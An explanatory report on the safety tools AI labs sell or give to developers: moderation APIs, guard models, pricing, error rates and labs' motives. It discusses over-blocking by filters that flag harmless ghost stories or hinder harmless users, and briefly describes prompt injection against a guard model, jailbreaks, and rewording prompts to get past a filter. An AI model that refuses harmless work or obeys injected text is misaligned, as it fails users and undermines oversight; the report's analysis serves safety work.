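# Safety tools that AI labs supply to developers, and the incentives behind them

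## The tools, their suppliers and their buyers

Companies that train large general-purpose AI models also supply other firms with tools for making AI applications safer. Some of these tools scan text and images for harmful content. Others test an application before its release or search its code for security holes. The suppliers give some away, bundle some with a model and charge for the rest.

A lab is a company that trains AI models and offers them to others. A developer is a firm or person that builds a product on a lab's model or uses a lab's safety tool. A safety tool is any product that helps developers detect, block, test for or repair harmful behaviour in their applications. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, often resell the labs' models to developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both labs and cloud companies, so they have reason to sell safety tools for models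 they did not train. The user deals only with the developer's product.

### One message through a homework chatbot

A small firm might build a homework chatbot for twelve-year-olds on a lab's model. A pupil with a creative-writing assignment might then ask it for a ghost story in which a monster attacks a village. The firm has to decide what should check the request before the model answers it, and what should check the story before the pupil reads it.

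To check the request, the firm can call a moderation API, a hosted service that takes text or images and returns scores for a fixed list of harms. OpenAI's developer guide describes a free one with 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and violence. For each category, the service returns a yes-or-no flag and a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers indicating greater confidence that the content belongs there. A list of harm categories with their definitions is called a harm taxonomy. OpenAI's violence category covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", which includes the ghost story and much of the material in a history course. The guide's sample image, a frame from a war film, scores above 0.8 for violence.

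At least one school product works this way. According to Skill Struck's *FAQ*, updated in January 2026, the company's chat system sends messages through OpenAI's moderation API before they reach Anthropic's Claude. Prompts about horror, death or monsters can set off the filter, even though the same prompts go through when typed straight into Claude. The company advises users to reword the prompt or explain its educational purpose.

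Harmless content that a tool flags is a false alarm, and harmful content that it lets through is a miss. Whether a flag is a false alarm depends on who is judging. The flag on the monster story may be correct by OpenAI's definition, but an English teacher would call it a false alarm. The firm can find out how many false alarms to expect only by running the tool on the kind of writing its pupils do.

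Safety classifiers can miss harmful content because they don't cover it, as well as because they misclassify it. Seven of OpenAI's 13 categories, including harassment and hate, work only on text. If a pupil uploads a photograph of a threatening note without any accompanying text, the harassment score is 0, and a firm that treats this as a clean result will miss the threat. The ordinary service also doesn't cover sexual images of children. OpenAI tells developers not to send it suspected material of this kind, and keeps a separate image classifier for organisations it has approved.

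If the request passes, the next safeguard is the model itself, which labs train to decline some requests. Some labs also put their own filters around it. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes two layers for its Gemini models. Protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation and dangerous weapons, stay on for every customer. Developers set the thresholds for a second layer, which covers harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For recent models, this second layer is off by default because, according to Google's *Safety settings*, the model's default behaviour covers most uses. A firm that changes nothing therefore relies on the model's training and the fixed protections. That may be fine for an office assistant, but the developer of a children's product ought to make that choice deliberately.

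Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, sells a tool called Bedrock Guardrails that checks both the user's request and the model's answer. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the tool first evaluates the request against all the developer's chosen filters in parallel. If a filter blocks the request, the pupil sees a prepared message and the firm pays for the check but not for the model. Otherwise, the model writes its answer and Guardrails evaluates that too. It can replace the answer with a prepared message or mask personal details in it. Blocking an answer costs the firm more than blocking a request, because it pays for the model's answer and both checks.

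OpenAI instead lets developers request moderation scores along with the answer. The model generates its answer as usual, and the scores for the request and the answer arrive together, so the developer's software has to hold the text back until it has checked them. This is a problem for chatbots that display words as the model produces them, because the scores arrive only once the answer is complete. The output check can also flag a refusal, because the refusal discusses the harmful thing the model declines to do. Moderation sometimes fails and returns an error rather than scores, and the developer then has to choose between showing an unchecked answer and showing nothing.

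A firm that doesn't want to send children's messages to another company can run a guard model, a separate AI model that checks what goes into or comes out of another model. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and fits on a single graphics processor. It has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model files and run them without the lab's servers, but Meta's download page, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, requires a request form and a licence agreement first.

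None of OpenAI's 13 categories covers a chatbot doing students' homework, which is probably the failure a teacher would complain about first. Khan Academy, the education charity behind the tutor Khanmigo, met this problem early. According to AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*, its first instructions to the model had to say that the fate of the world depended on not giving the answer. To enforce rules specific to their product, developers need tools they can customize. Amazon lets developers name "denied topics", and Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* describes custom categories that developers train by uploading examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard model that checks content against rules the developer writes.

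The developer also decides what happens after a flag. When Khanmigo flags a child's conversation, the adult linked to the child's account receives an email and a notice inside the product, according to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* In *Why was my conversation with Khanmigo flagged?*, Khan Academy says that the reviewing technology comes from OpenAI and acknowledges that it sometimes flags content it should allow, because it is designed for safety, performance and cost together. Khan Academy adds in *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* that human reviewers supplement the software. Under this arrangement, a false alarm about a ghost story interrupts the pupil and also sends an email to the linked adult.

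Two other kinds of tool are used before any pupil types a word. Test kits, such as the open-source Promptfoo, send an application difficult or hostile prompts and record its responses. Meta's *Llama Protections* includes a set called CyberSecEval, which measures how often a model writes insecure code, helps with cyberattacks or follows instructions hidden in text it has to read, known as prompt injection. One of its tests counts refusals of requests that only sound dangerous, which amounts to a false-alarm rate for the model. These tests all concern security and do not measure how the firm's chatbot handles a distressed child, so the firm must write its own test prompts for that or pay people to judge the answers. Human judgement need not cost much at small scale. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list gives an example in which human raters compare two models on 50 prompts for a total of $11.06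 when the customer supplies the raters.

Scanners examine the chatbot's code. The chatbot is ordinary software with logins and a database, and an AI model may have written much of it. Meta offers LlamaFirewall, which can detect both insecure code and prompt injection. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, who built it, report that Meta uses it in its production systems. Google offers CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs security flaws, and charges for it by the token, a fragment of a word. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists an introductory rate of $0.75 per million tokens read and $3.75 per million written when CodeMender uses Google's recent Flash models. Both rates double on January 1, 2027.

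### What each supplier offers in late 2026

The table below covers the tools that check messages in a running product, with their US list prices. Amazon and Microsoft bill for text in blocks of up to 1,000 characters, and Google bills by the token.

Most entries come from the suppliers' own current pages. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) confirms that the moderation API is free within rate limits. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* gives the terms for Google's main product, and Mistral AI's *Pricing* gives those for the French lab Mistral. Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane* gives the free allowance for the product formerly called Azure AI Content Safety. The paid rate comes from Turbo360's guide to costs on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's row is based on information from its customer Skill Struck and covers only the moderation that works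 inside Claude.

| Supplier | Product | Hosted or downloadable | Price | Works with rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Omni-moderation, a moderation API | Hosted | Free, with rate limits | Yes; Skill Struck uses it in front of Claude |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model in two sizes | Downloadable | Free; AWS also rents it out, from $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.20 written | Yes |
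| Google Cloud | Model Armor | Hosted | Free up to 2 million tokens a month, then $0.10 per million; bundled with some security subscriptions | Yes, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama models |
| Google | Gemini safety filters | Hosted | Bundled with Gemini | No |
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 | Downloadable | Free; the developer supplies the hardware | Designed for Llama 4 |
| Microsoft | Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane | Hosted; offline version by yearly commitment | 5,000 text records free a month; paid tier $0.38 per 1,000 | Yes; it takes text from people or models |
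| AWS | Bedrock Guardrails | Hosted | $0.15 per 1,000 text units for content filters, the same again for denied topics; word filters free | Yes, including OpenAI and Gemini models |
| Anthropic, per Skill Struck | Moderation inside Claude | Hosted | Bundled with Claude | No |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Moderation 2 | Hosted | Free | Yes; it classifies any text |

Most of the stand-alone tools work with a competitor's model. *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, AWS's price list for its European cloud, advertises Guardrails for use with OpenAI and Gemini models, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) extends the offer to models that customers host themselves. Suppliers also offer each other's tools. Amazon rents out OpenAI's guard model, and Microsoft's catalogue includes an older one from Meta, *Llama Guard 3 8B*. The homework firm could buy its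 model from one lab, buy its input check from another, and pay a third company to run a guard model on the output.

Meta's tools are the most closely tied to one model family, Llama, which is no longer the company's newest. Meta's developer site now leads with its Muse models. It still lists the Llama protections, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still documents a companion tool, but a developer who adopts Llama Guard 4 today gets a guard built for Llama 4. Mistral's service is more up to date. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026) dates the current version to March 2026. That version adds detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The first version was the same service that moderated the company's own chatbot, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024).

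Suppose the homework firm handles 100,000 exchanges a month, each with a 200-character question and a 1,500-character answer, the sizes AWS uses in its worked example. Each exchange fills three billing blocks, one for the question and two for the answer. Amazon's content filters would cost $45 a month, or $90 with denied topics. Microsoft's service would cost $114, and Google's about $4, assuming roughly four characters per token. OpenAI and Mistral would charge nothing as long as the firm stayed within their limits.

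These sums are small, but how they compare with the model's own bill depends on the model. At Amazon's prices in Northern Virginia, the same 100,000 exchanges on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would cost about $1,265, excluding the chatbot's standing instructions and the earlier turns of each conversation. Amazon's content filters would add less than 4% to that. On the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the exchanges would cost about $51, and the same filters would nearly double the bill. Firms with thin margins and a cheap model therefore have the most reason to skip a paid check and would benefit most if it were free.

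Free allowances can also run out. Microsoft's covers about 1,600 exchanges of this size a month, after which the free service stops. The firm would have to notice that it had stopped, and to have decided beforehand what the chatbot should do without the service.

Prices for paid tools have fallen. Zarfati (2023), in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, announced Microsoft's service at $0.75 per 1,000 text records, about twice the present rate. Amazon cut its content-filter price by 80% in December 2024, from $0.75 to $0.15 per 1,000 units, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). The same filter costs more in Amazon's European cloud, at about €0.26 per 1,000 units.

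Cost, then, is a weak barrier to adding some kind of check. Whether the checks do any good, and for whom, is harder to settle. Four claims about their effects deserve a test against the evidence:

1. Safety tools from labs raise the industry's baseline, meaning the level of protection in the least protected products on the market, as distinct from the average.
2. They create dependence, which is the cost a developer would bear if a supplier changed, repriced or withdrew a tool (as Google decided to do with Perspective API, its free service for scoring comments), or monoculture, in which many products rely on the same or similar tools and fail on the same cases.
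3. They move legal liability for harm away from labs and onto developers.
4. They define safety in ways that suit the seller.

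## How the tools reach a verdict

How useful a check is depends on the mistakes it makes, which follow largely from how it works. Most tools that check messages take one of two approaches. A fixed classifier learns a set of harm categories from labelled examples before any developer uses it, and returns a score for each category. A policy-reading guard model receives the developer's written rules with each message and judges the message against them. OpenAI supplies both kinds and runs them one after the other in its own products.

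### Scores from a fixed classifier

OpenAI's moderation API is a fixed classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built an early version. The team first wrote a taxonomy that separated, for example, threats of violence from neutral descriptions of it. Annotators then labelled text samples by these definitions, and the team met regularly to go over borderline cases and tighten the instructions.

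Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so labelling random prompts would have produced few examples of either. The team therefore used the current version of the classifier to choose much of what people labelled next, a method called active learning. The selection included messages with high scores, messages with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain, and some random ones. In a test, about 40% of the messages chosen this way deserved at least one harm label, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. For the rarest categories, the team used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to write artificial examples.

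The team then trained a small GPT model on the labelled text, with a separate output for each of eight categories, until its scores came close to the human labels. Such a classifier is not given the written policy. OpenAI explains that it has to infer the rules from what the labelled examples have in common, and it can infer the wrong ones. Of the 21 training examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were labelled as undesired, which is probably why the classifier sometimes flagged the phrase even when it appeared alone.

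The current version, omni-moderation, dates from September 2024. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced it as a model based on GPT-4o, with two new categories for advice on wrongdoing, for a total of 13. OpenAI's information sheet for developers is dated June 2026, but its test results come from the 2024 launch, and OpenAI acknowledges there that they leave out newer datasets and models.

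The sheet gives one number per category, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the tool flags. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and reduces recall. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, and the area under it summarises how well the scores rank harmful messages above harmless ones.

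Suppose a test has five messages, two of them harmful, and the harmful ones get the highest and third-highest scores. Flagging only the top message catches one harmful message with no false alarms, so precision is 1. Catching both means flagging three messages, one of them harmless, so precision falls to 2/3. The average of these two values, about 0.83, is a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking gets a value of 1, and a random one gets roughly the share of harmful messages in the test.

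Omni-moderation's area under the curve ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Self-harm scores 0.841, but instructions for self-harm score only 0.673. All seven subcategories score below their parent categories. This may be partly because harmful examples are rarer in the subcategories, and the area tends to fall when a test contains fewer of them.

A developer can use these numbers to see which categories to trust less, but not to estimate how many false alarms to expect, because they summarise performance across all thresholds and the sheet gives no precision or recall for the ready-made yes-or-no flag. The main test also uses OpenAI's own definitions of harm, which favours OpenAI's tool. When Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Google's Perspective API, each tool mostly did better on data labelled with its own categories.

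A developer could follow the published method but would probably lack the data. In one experiment, the team trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on messages from OpenAI's real traffic, where it reached an area of only 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised this to 0.086, while adding 60,000 labelled messages from the real traffic raised it to 0.621. Few firms outside the labs and the large platforms handle enough messages to collect a set like that, which makes a ready-made classifier attractive. But it may work less well for the homework firm, because a classifier does best on the kind of traffic it learned from, and twelve-year-olds' homework may look quite different from OpenAI's traffic.

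### Thresholds and rare harms

Developers can use omni-moderation's flags unchanged or set their own thresholds on the scores. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

If the scores are true probabilities, the best threshold depends only on the harm done by a false alarm, F, and the harm done by a miss, M. Flagging a message that has probability p of being harmful does (1 − p)F of harm on average, and letting it through does pM. Flagging therefore does less harm whenever p is above F/(F + M). A firm that considers the two errors equally bad should set the threshold at 0.5, while one that considers a missed message about self-harm 50 times as bad as a needless alert should set it at 1/51, or about 0.02.

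OpenAI says it calibrated omni-moderation's scores to reflect probabilities, but calibration depends on the mix of messages. A score of 0.3 that corresponds to a 30% chance of harm in one product may overstate the chance in another where harm is rarer. OpenAI also warns in its developer guide that developers may need to reset their thresholds when it upgrades the model, although it promised at launch that scores would be more consistent across future versions.

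When harmful messages are rare, most of a tool's flags can be wrong. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 messages are harmful, and that a tool catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages, but it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only about 15% of its flags are right, even though it classifies about 95% of all messages correctly.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table below uses the same 100,000 messages and adds invented error rates for a higher and a lower threshold.

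| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 70%, wrongly flags 1%) | 700 | 300 | 990 | 41% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Low (catches 97%, wrongly flags 15%) | 970 | 30 | 14,850 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 200 more harmful messages and adds 3,960 false alarms, about 20 for each extra catch. Lowering it again to low catches only 70 more and adds 9,900 false alarms, about 141 for each. Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on the harm. They might be for suicidal messages if a flag only brings up a helpline number, but they almost certainly aren't for mild insults if a flag ends the lesson.

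Real rates of harm are often far below 1%. Markov and colleagues found a rate of 0.04% for self-harm. At that rate, the tool in the middle row would catch 36 of the 40 harmful messages in every 100,000 and raise 4,998 false alarms, so about one flag in 140 would be right. Some harms are even rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with its GPT-5.6 Sol model would break the company's harassment policy.

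Misses and false alarms affect different people. A miss can hurt the pupil who reads the answer, or the target of a threat, and the firm may later face a complaint or a lawsuit. A false alarm affects the pupil and the adult who gets the email, and the firm pays for any human review. At one minute per flag, a reviewer would need about 98 hours to check the 5,850 flags in the middle row. OpenAI supplies the scores free and bears none of these harms or expenses directly.

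False alarms affect some users more than others. An early version of OpenAI's classifier gave the words "black women" a high score for hate. The team added artificial examples that paired the same insults with people and with objects such as blankets. This reduced the problem, but words such as "gay" could still raise the hate score, and OpenAI repeats its general warning about bias for the current model. A pupil writing about her black or gay relatives could therefore set off the filter more often than her classmates.

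### A guard model that reads the rules

A threshold makes a classifier stricter or looser across a whole category, so it can't make an exception for fiction or for one school's rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, can make such exceptions because it takes the developer's policy as input with each message, then writes out its reasoning and a verdict. OpenAI first developed this approach for internal use, training a reasoning model by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments under a given policy.

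An illustrative policy for the homework chatbot might have three lines:

- Return VIOLATES or SAFE, and name the rule that decided it.
- VIOLATES: requests for gore, or for violence against a real person.
- SAFE: requests for violence in fiction or history, without gore.

Suppose a pupil asks for a ghost story, with no blood, in which the monster eats Mr Hill, the maths teacher. The model might reason that the VIOLATES rule applies because Mr Hill appears to be a real person and the monster eats him, and that the SAFE rule also applies because the story is fiction without gore. The policy doesn't specify which rule takes precedence, so the model could return either verdict.

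The firm can fix this by adding a fourth line: "If both rules apply, return VIOLATES." The story about Mr Hill should then fail the check, while the same story about an invented teacher should pass. If the staff find this too strict for a joke about a maths teacher, they can reverse the line the same afternoon. Changing a fixed classifier in this way would require new labelled examples and retraining. OpenAI's violence category covers both stories, whether the teacher is real or invented.

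OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the open-source safety group ROOST, recommends stating which rule takes precedence, defining key terms, including four to six short examples, and avoiding words such as "usually". Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, so the three lines above would be too short for real use. Instead of writing a policy from scratch, firms can adapt the teen-safety policies that OpenAI publishes as prompts, which cover graphic violence and violent roleplay among other subjects.

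The wording of a policy affects a policy-reading guard's verdicts much as a threshold affects a classifier's. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter meant to stop confidential data from leaking through AI coding agents. The filter judged 96.8% of 927 test prompts correctly with a full policy in plain language, but only 64.6% with a one-line policy. Putting the full policy's content into JSON, a structured data format, lowered accuracy to 90.7%.

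OpenAI's own tests show that a written policy doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models had to judge each text under several policies at once, and a result counted only if every judgment was right. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI adapted to make it. This standard is demanding, because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. Still, OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it advises developers who give the model several policies to test whether accuracy suffers.

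Some errors come from the model's earlier training. A guard model trained on thousands of violent texts labelled unsafe may keep marking such texts unsafe after the developer has permitted them. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, tested for this by adding and removing rules so that the correct verdict on the same content could change. The team's guard model, trained on such reversals, averaged about 74% accuracy, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

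Other models flag too many harmless messages. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 caught 93.8% of violations in tests with user-defined policies, but only 69.3% of its flags were right. Its overall accuracy was 76.1%, which implies that half of the test messages broke the policy and that the model flagged about 42% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of messages broke the policy, the same error rates would leave about 2% of flags right. Everyday harmless messages are probably easier to judge than those in a benchmark, so the share of correct flags should be higher in everyday use. On another benchmark, 88.9% of GPT-5.2's flags were right, but it caught only 74.9% of violations.

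The written reasoning can help a developer find out why a message failed, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. The message under review can carry a prompt injection, such as an order to return SAFE. In one chat test, users tried to make the models say a phrase that their instructions forbade. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it came from. OpenAI doesn't intend gpt-oss-safeguard for chat, and the test didn't measure how well it classifies messages, but a developer would be wise to try the same attack on its own guard.

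Reasoning also takes time. *LPG* (2026) presents a guard that reasons in compressed form instead of writing its reasoning out. It averaged 748 milliseconds per check, about 11 times faster than a small model that reasons in full text. The slower model therefore needed around eight seconds, a long time for a pupil to wait before an answer begins to appear. Some checks can also take much longer than the average suggests. Half of *PolicyGuard*'s checks finished within 0.67 seconds, but one in 20 took about 2.4 seconds or longer.

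For a small firm, the delay is likely to matter more than the price. If each check involves a 500-token policy, a 50-token message and 300 tokens of reasoning, 100,000 checks would cost about $10 at the lowest rates Amazon charges for gpt-oss-safeguard. At those rates, a platform checking a billion posts a month would pay nearly $100,000, and would have good reason to look for a way to check fewer.

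### How OpenAI combines them

OpenAI reduces the cost and delay by running its reasoning model on only part of the traffic. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it first uses small, fast classifiers, like those behind the moderation API, to find relevant content. These are designed for high recall, so they miss few relevant messages but raise more false alarms. An internal reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then judges the selected content against a detailed taxonomy.

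The earlier example of 100,000 messages shows why this helps. If the classifier at the middle threshold passes its 5,850 flagged messages to a reasoning model, that model reads less than 6% of the traffic. Suppose it catches 90% of the harmful messages it reads and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would confirm 810 of the 900 harmful messages and about 248 of the 4,950 harmless ones, raising the share of correct flags from 15% to about 77%. But total misses would rise from 100 to 190, because the reasoning model would miss 90 harmful messages and would never receive the 100 that the classifier missed.

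This calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If one model misclassifies a message, the other is more likely to misclassify it too, so the second check would probably remove fewer false alarms than calculated. OpenAI's classifier also has an easier task than the one in the illustration, because it only has to recognise that a message concerns a topic such as biology, and the reasoning model then judges whether the message is harmful.

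Even so, the reasoning uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI said in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The company often launches a new product with strict policies and relatively heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks occur in practice. For image generation and its Sora 2 video model, Safety Reasoner checks outputs as the system produces them. In some other cases it runs in the background, so users don't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if it finds something unsafe.

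By July 2026, OpenAI was using a similar two-stage system to guard its GPT-5.6 models against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Fast topic classifiers scan conversations and send anything they flag to a reasoning model, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, that can block the answer. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, additional classifiers monitor activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while it runs a further check.

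The two-stage system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content on deliberately difficult test cases. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with these figures. It acknowledges that its stricter cybersecurity blocking can hinder harmless users, and it lets them retry their prompts on a less capable model. In September 2026, OpenAI built on the same layers for GPT-6 Astra and added a monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself.

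A developer can build a smaller version from OpenAI's public tools by running omni-moderation first and gpt-oss-safeguard second. It can't add activation classifiers to a hosted model without access to the model's internal calculations. It also doesn't get Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's best safety reasoning model, which scored 52.2% on the test with several policies, against 46.3% for the larger public model. The two scored about the same on an older moderation test.

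The homework firm's chain would be weakest at its first step, because omni-moderation has no category for requests to do a pupil's homework. It can pick out a violent ghost story for closer review. To catch homework requests, the firm would have to send every request to the reasoning model or train its own small classifier.

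## Why a lab supplies safety tools, and how much it will invest

OpenAI pays to run a moderation service that earns it nothing directly, and lets developers use it to check a competitor's model. Amazon charges for a similar check. A supplier could have several motives for offering safety tools, and each would favour different terms. The table lists seven motives and, for each, the terms a lab would probably choose if it had no other.

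| Motive | Price | Licence and conditions | Rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling more of the model | Free or bundled | Use only with the lab's own model | Excluded |
| Winning cautious customers | Bundled, or at a price such customers accept | Promises about privacy and reliability | Covered if customers use several models |
| Protecting reputation | Free | On by default and hard to switch off | Excluded |
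| Gathering data | Free | Hosted, with a right to learn from what passes through | Covered |
| Setting the standard | Free | Anyone may download, change and reuse it | Covered |
| Forestalling regulation | Free or cheap | Few conditions and plenty of publicity | Covered |
| Public benefit | Free, even to people who will never buy the model | Few conditions | Covered |

Several rows of the table are similar, so a tool's terms can be evidence against a motive more easily than they can confirm one. A supplier can also have more than one motive.

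### Selling more of the model

Two goods are complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as cheaper printers raise demand for ink. A model and a check on its output are complements for the homework firm, because it won't let twelve-year-olds use an unchecked chatbot. A free check makes the model cheaper for the firm to use.

Suppose a lab earns $500 a month from a customer's use of its model and would spend $20 a month running that customer's checks. If the customer has a 50% chance of choosing this lab when checks aren't free, the lab can expect to earn $250. With free checks it keeps $480 from each sale, so it comes out ahead only if they raise the chance of a sale above about 52%. Giving the same checks to a customer who uses a rival's model would cost the lab $20 a month and earn it nothing. Free checks would also use up all the revenue from a customer who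 uses a cheap model and brings in only $20 a month. A lab that cared only about model sales would therefore give checks to its own customers, turn everyone else away and limit heavy use.

OpenAI's first terms came close to this. In August 2022, its announcement *New and improved content moderation tooling* offered free moderation of content generated through OpenAI's API, the interface that developers' software uses to reach its models. Reports from that week describe limited access for other traffic. SiliconANGLE (2022) mentioned a fee, while Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Releases New & Improved GPT-Based Moderation Tools* described a beta version with restrictions. The announcement, as it now reads, says OpenAI doesn't support third-party traffic.

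The documentation was once even stricter. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Can the moderation API be used or non OpenAI related content?*, a developer asked to use only OpenAI's moderation service. A reply quoted the documentation, which allowed free checks on the inputs and outputs of OpenAI's API and added, "We currently disallow other use cases." OpenAI later changed this to say the service was free for "most developers", according to users who compared the two versions in *Can I use Open AI Moderation API agaist non-Open AI content?* Some of them expected OpenAI to start charging for other uses.

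OpenAI made its new moderation model free for all developers in September 2024. A forum summary of the launch, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, says rate limits depend on the developer's usage tier, so heavier customers probably get a larger allowance. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, developers can submit text or images for moderation without calling another OpenAI model. OpenAI's help page, *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*, describes access slightly more narrowly. It says the service is free "for OpenAI API users", which could mean anyone with an account or only those who also pay for a model. Skill Struck uses the service in front of Claude, which suggests that in practice anyone with an account can use it for free.

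OpenAI's interest in selling models explains its 2022 terms well, but its present terms less well. OpenAI may still hope to sell models to developers who come for moderation, since they already have an account and know how to call its services. Those sales would be slower and less certain than under the original terms.

Google and Microsoft follow the older pattern more closely. Google includes adjustable filters with Gemini and charges for Model Armor, which also works with rival models, once a customer exceeds a free allowance. Microsoft sells Content Safety as a separate service, but its *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes protection against harmful content as part of the service through which the company rents out OpenAI's models. Both companies therefore provide a safety check at no extra charge to customers who already pay them for the model.

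Cloud companies also have a reason to make their safety tools work with rivals' models. Amazon earns money when a developer rents an OpenAI model through its cloud, so Guardrails can help it sell computing services even when the developer doesn't use Amazon's own models. Amazon still charges for Guardrails, though it cut the price by 80% in 2024. The cut could reflect competition, lower running costs or a wish to attract more cloud business.

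### What the terms suggest about other motives

Business customers are valuable to labs. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead over its competitors largely to its early focus on these customers. A school or bank may refuse to use a model without some protection, whatever the price. OpenAI made this argument in 2022, when it said that moderation could open up "sensitive settings, like education". It gave the example of Inworld, a customer that used the moderation service to keep its AI characters suitable for their audiences.

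Cautious customers also care about who reads their data. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* previews Private Safety Processing, a system that checks for abuse without giving OpenAI's staff access to customers' content, even when it flags that content. OpenAI says customers told it they needed predictability about how it would protect their content. Data terms may affect sales at Anthropic too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-sale filing, Mowshowitz (2026) lists data retention problems with its Fable model among the reasons for a difficult third quarter. The privacy terms therefore fit the motive of winning cautious customers well, but they don't explain why OpenAI moderates rival models for free.

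A lab worried about its reputation would want protections on by default, because a newspaper reporting a harmful answer might name the model as well as the product. OpenAI provides moderation scores only when a developer requests them. Google turns protections on by default only for the most severe harms and leaves its adjustable filters off by default on recent models. Treating severe and mild harms differently makes sense if labs expect the worst failures to damage them and the milder ones to embarrass mainly the developer. It would also make sense if labs thought customers disagreed more about mild harms.

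Data could be a strong motive, given how much OpenAI's early classifier improved when the team trained it on labelled messages from real traffic. But OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company doesn't train on what API customers send or receive unless they choose to share it. The information sheet for OpenAI's current moderation model lists de-identified real-world data among the model's training sources. That data could come from customers who opted in or from OpenAI's consumer products, so it doesn't show that OpenAI runs the free service to collect examples. Suppliers of downloadable guard models get even less data, since the messages stay on the developer's own machines.

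The motive of setting a standard fits the downloadable tools better. A company that wants others to adopt its categories has reason to give away the model, the rules and the test. OpenAI did some of this in 2022, when it released a test dataset labelled with its own categories alongside its moderation service, and it went further with gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. The motive fits Llama Guard 4 less well, because Meta puts it behind a request form and a licence. Meta also designed it for Llama 4, which limits how far it could become a common standard.

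A lab trying to prevent new rules might offer the same free tool as a lab trying to help, so the terms are little help in judging whether a lab wants to avoid regulation. The labs' public statements make this motive even harder to judge. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, describes how the two companies' chief executives called for regulation and independent testing of advanced models. Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies appeared to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules, at a time when both needed money from investors. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training. The dispute concerned the most advanced models, so it is weak evidence about why either company would moderate a homework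 chatbot.

A lab may also want rules that bind its competitors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company won't slow the development of advanced models on its own and that any slowdown must apply across the industry. If a safety measure is expensive, a company that adopts it alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and regulation removes that disadvantage.

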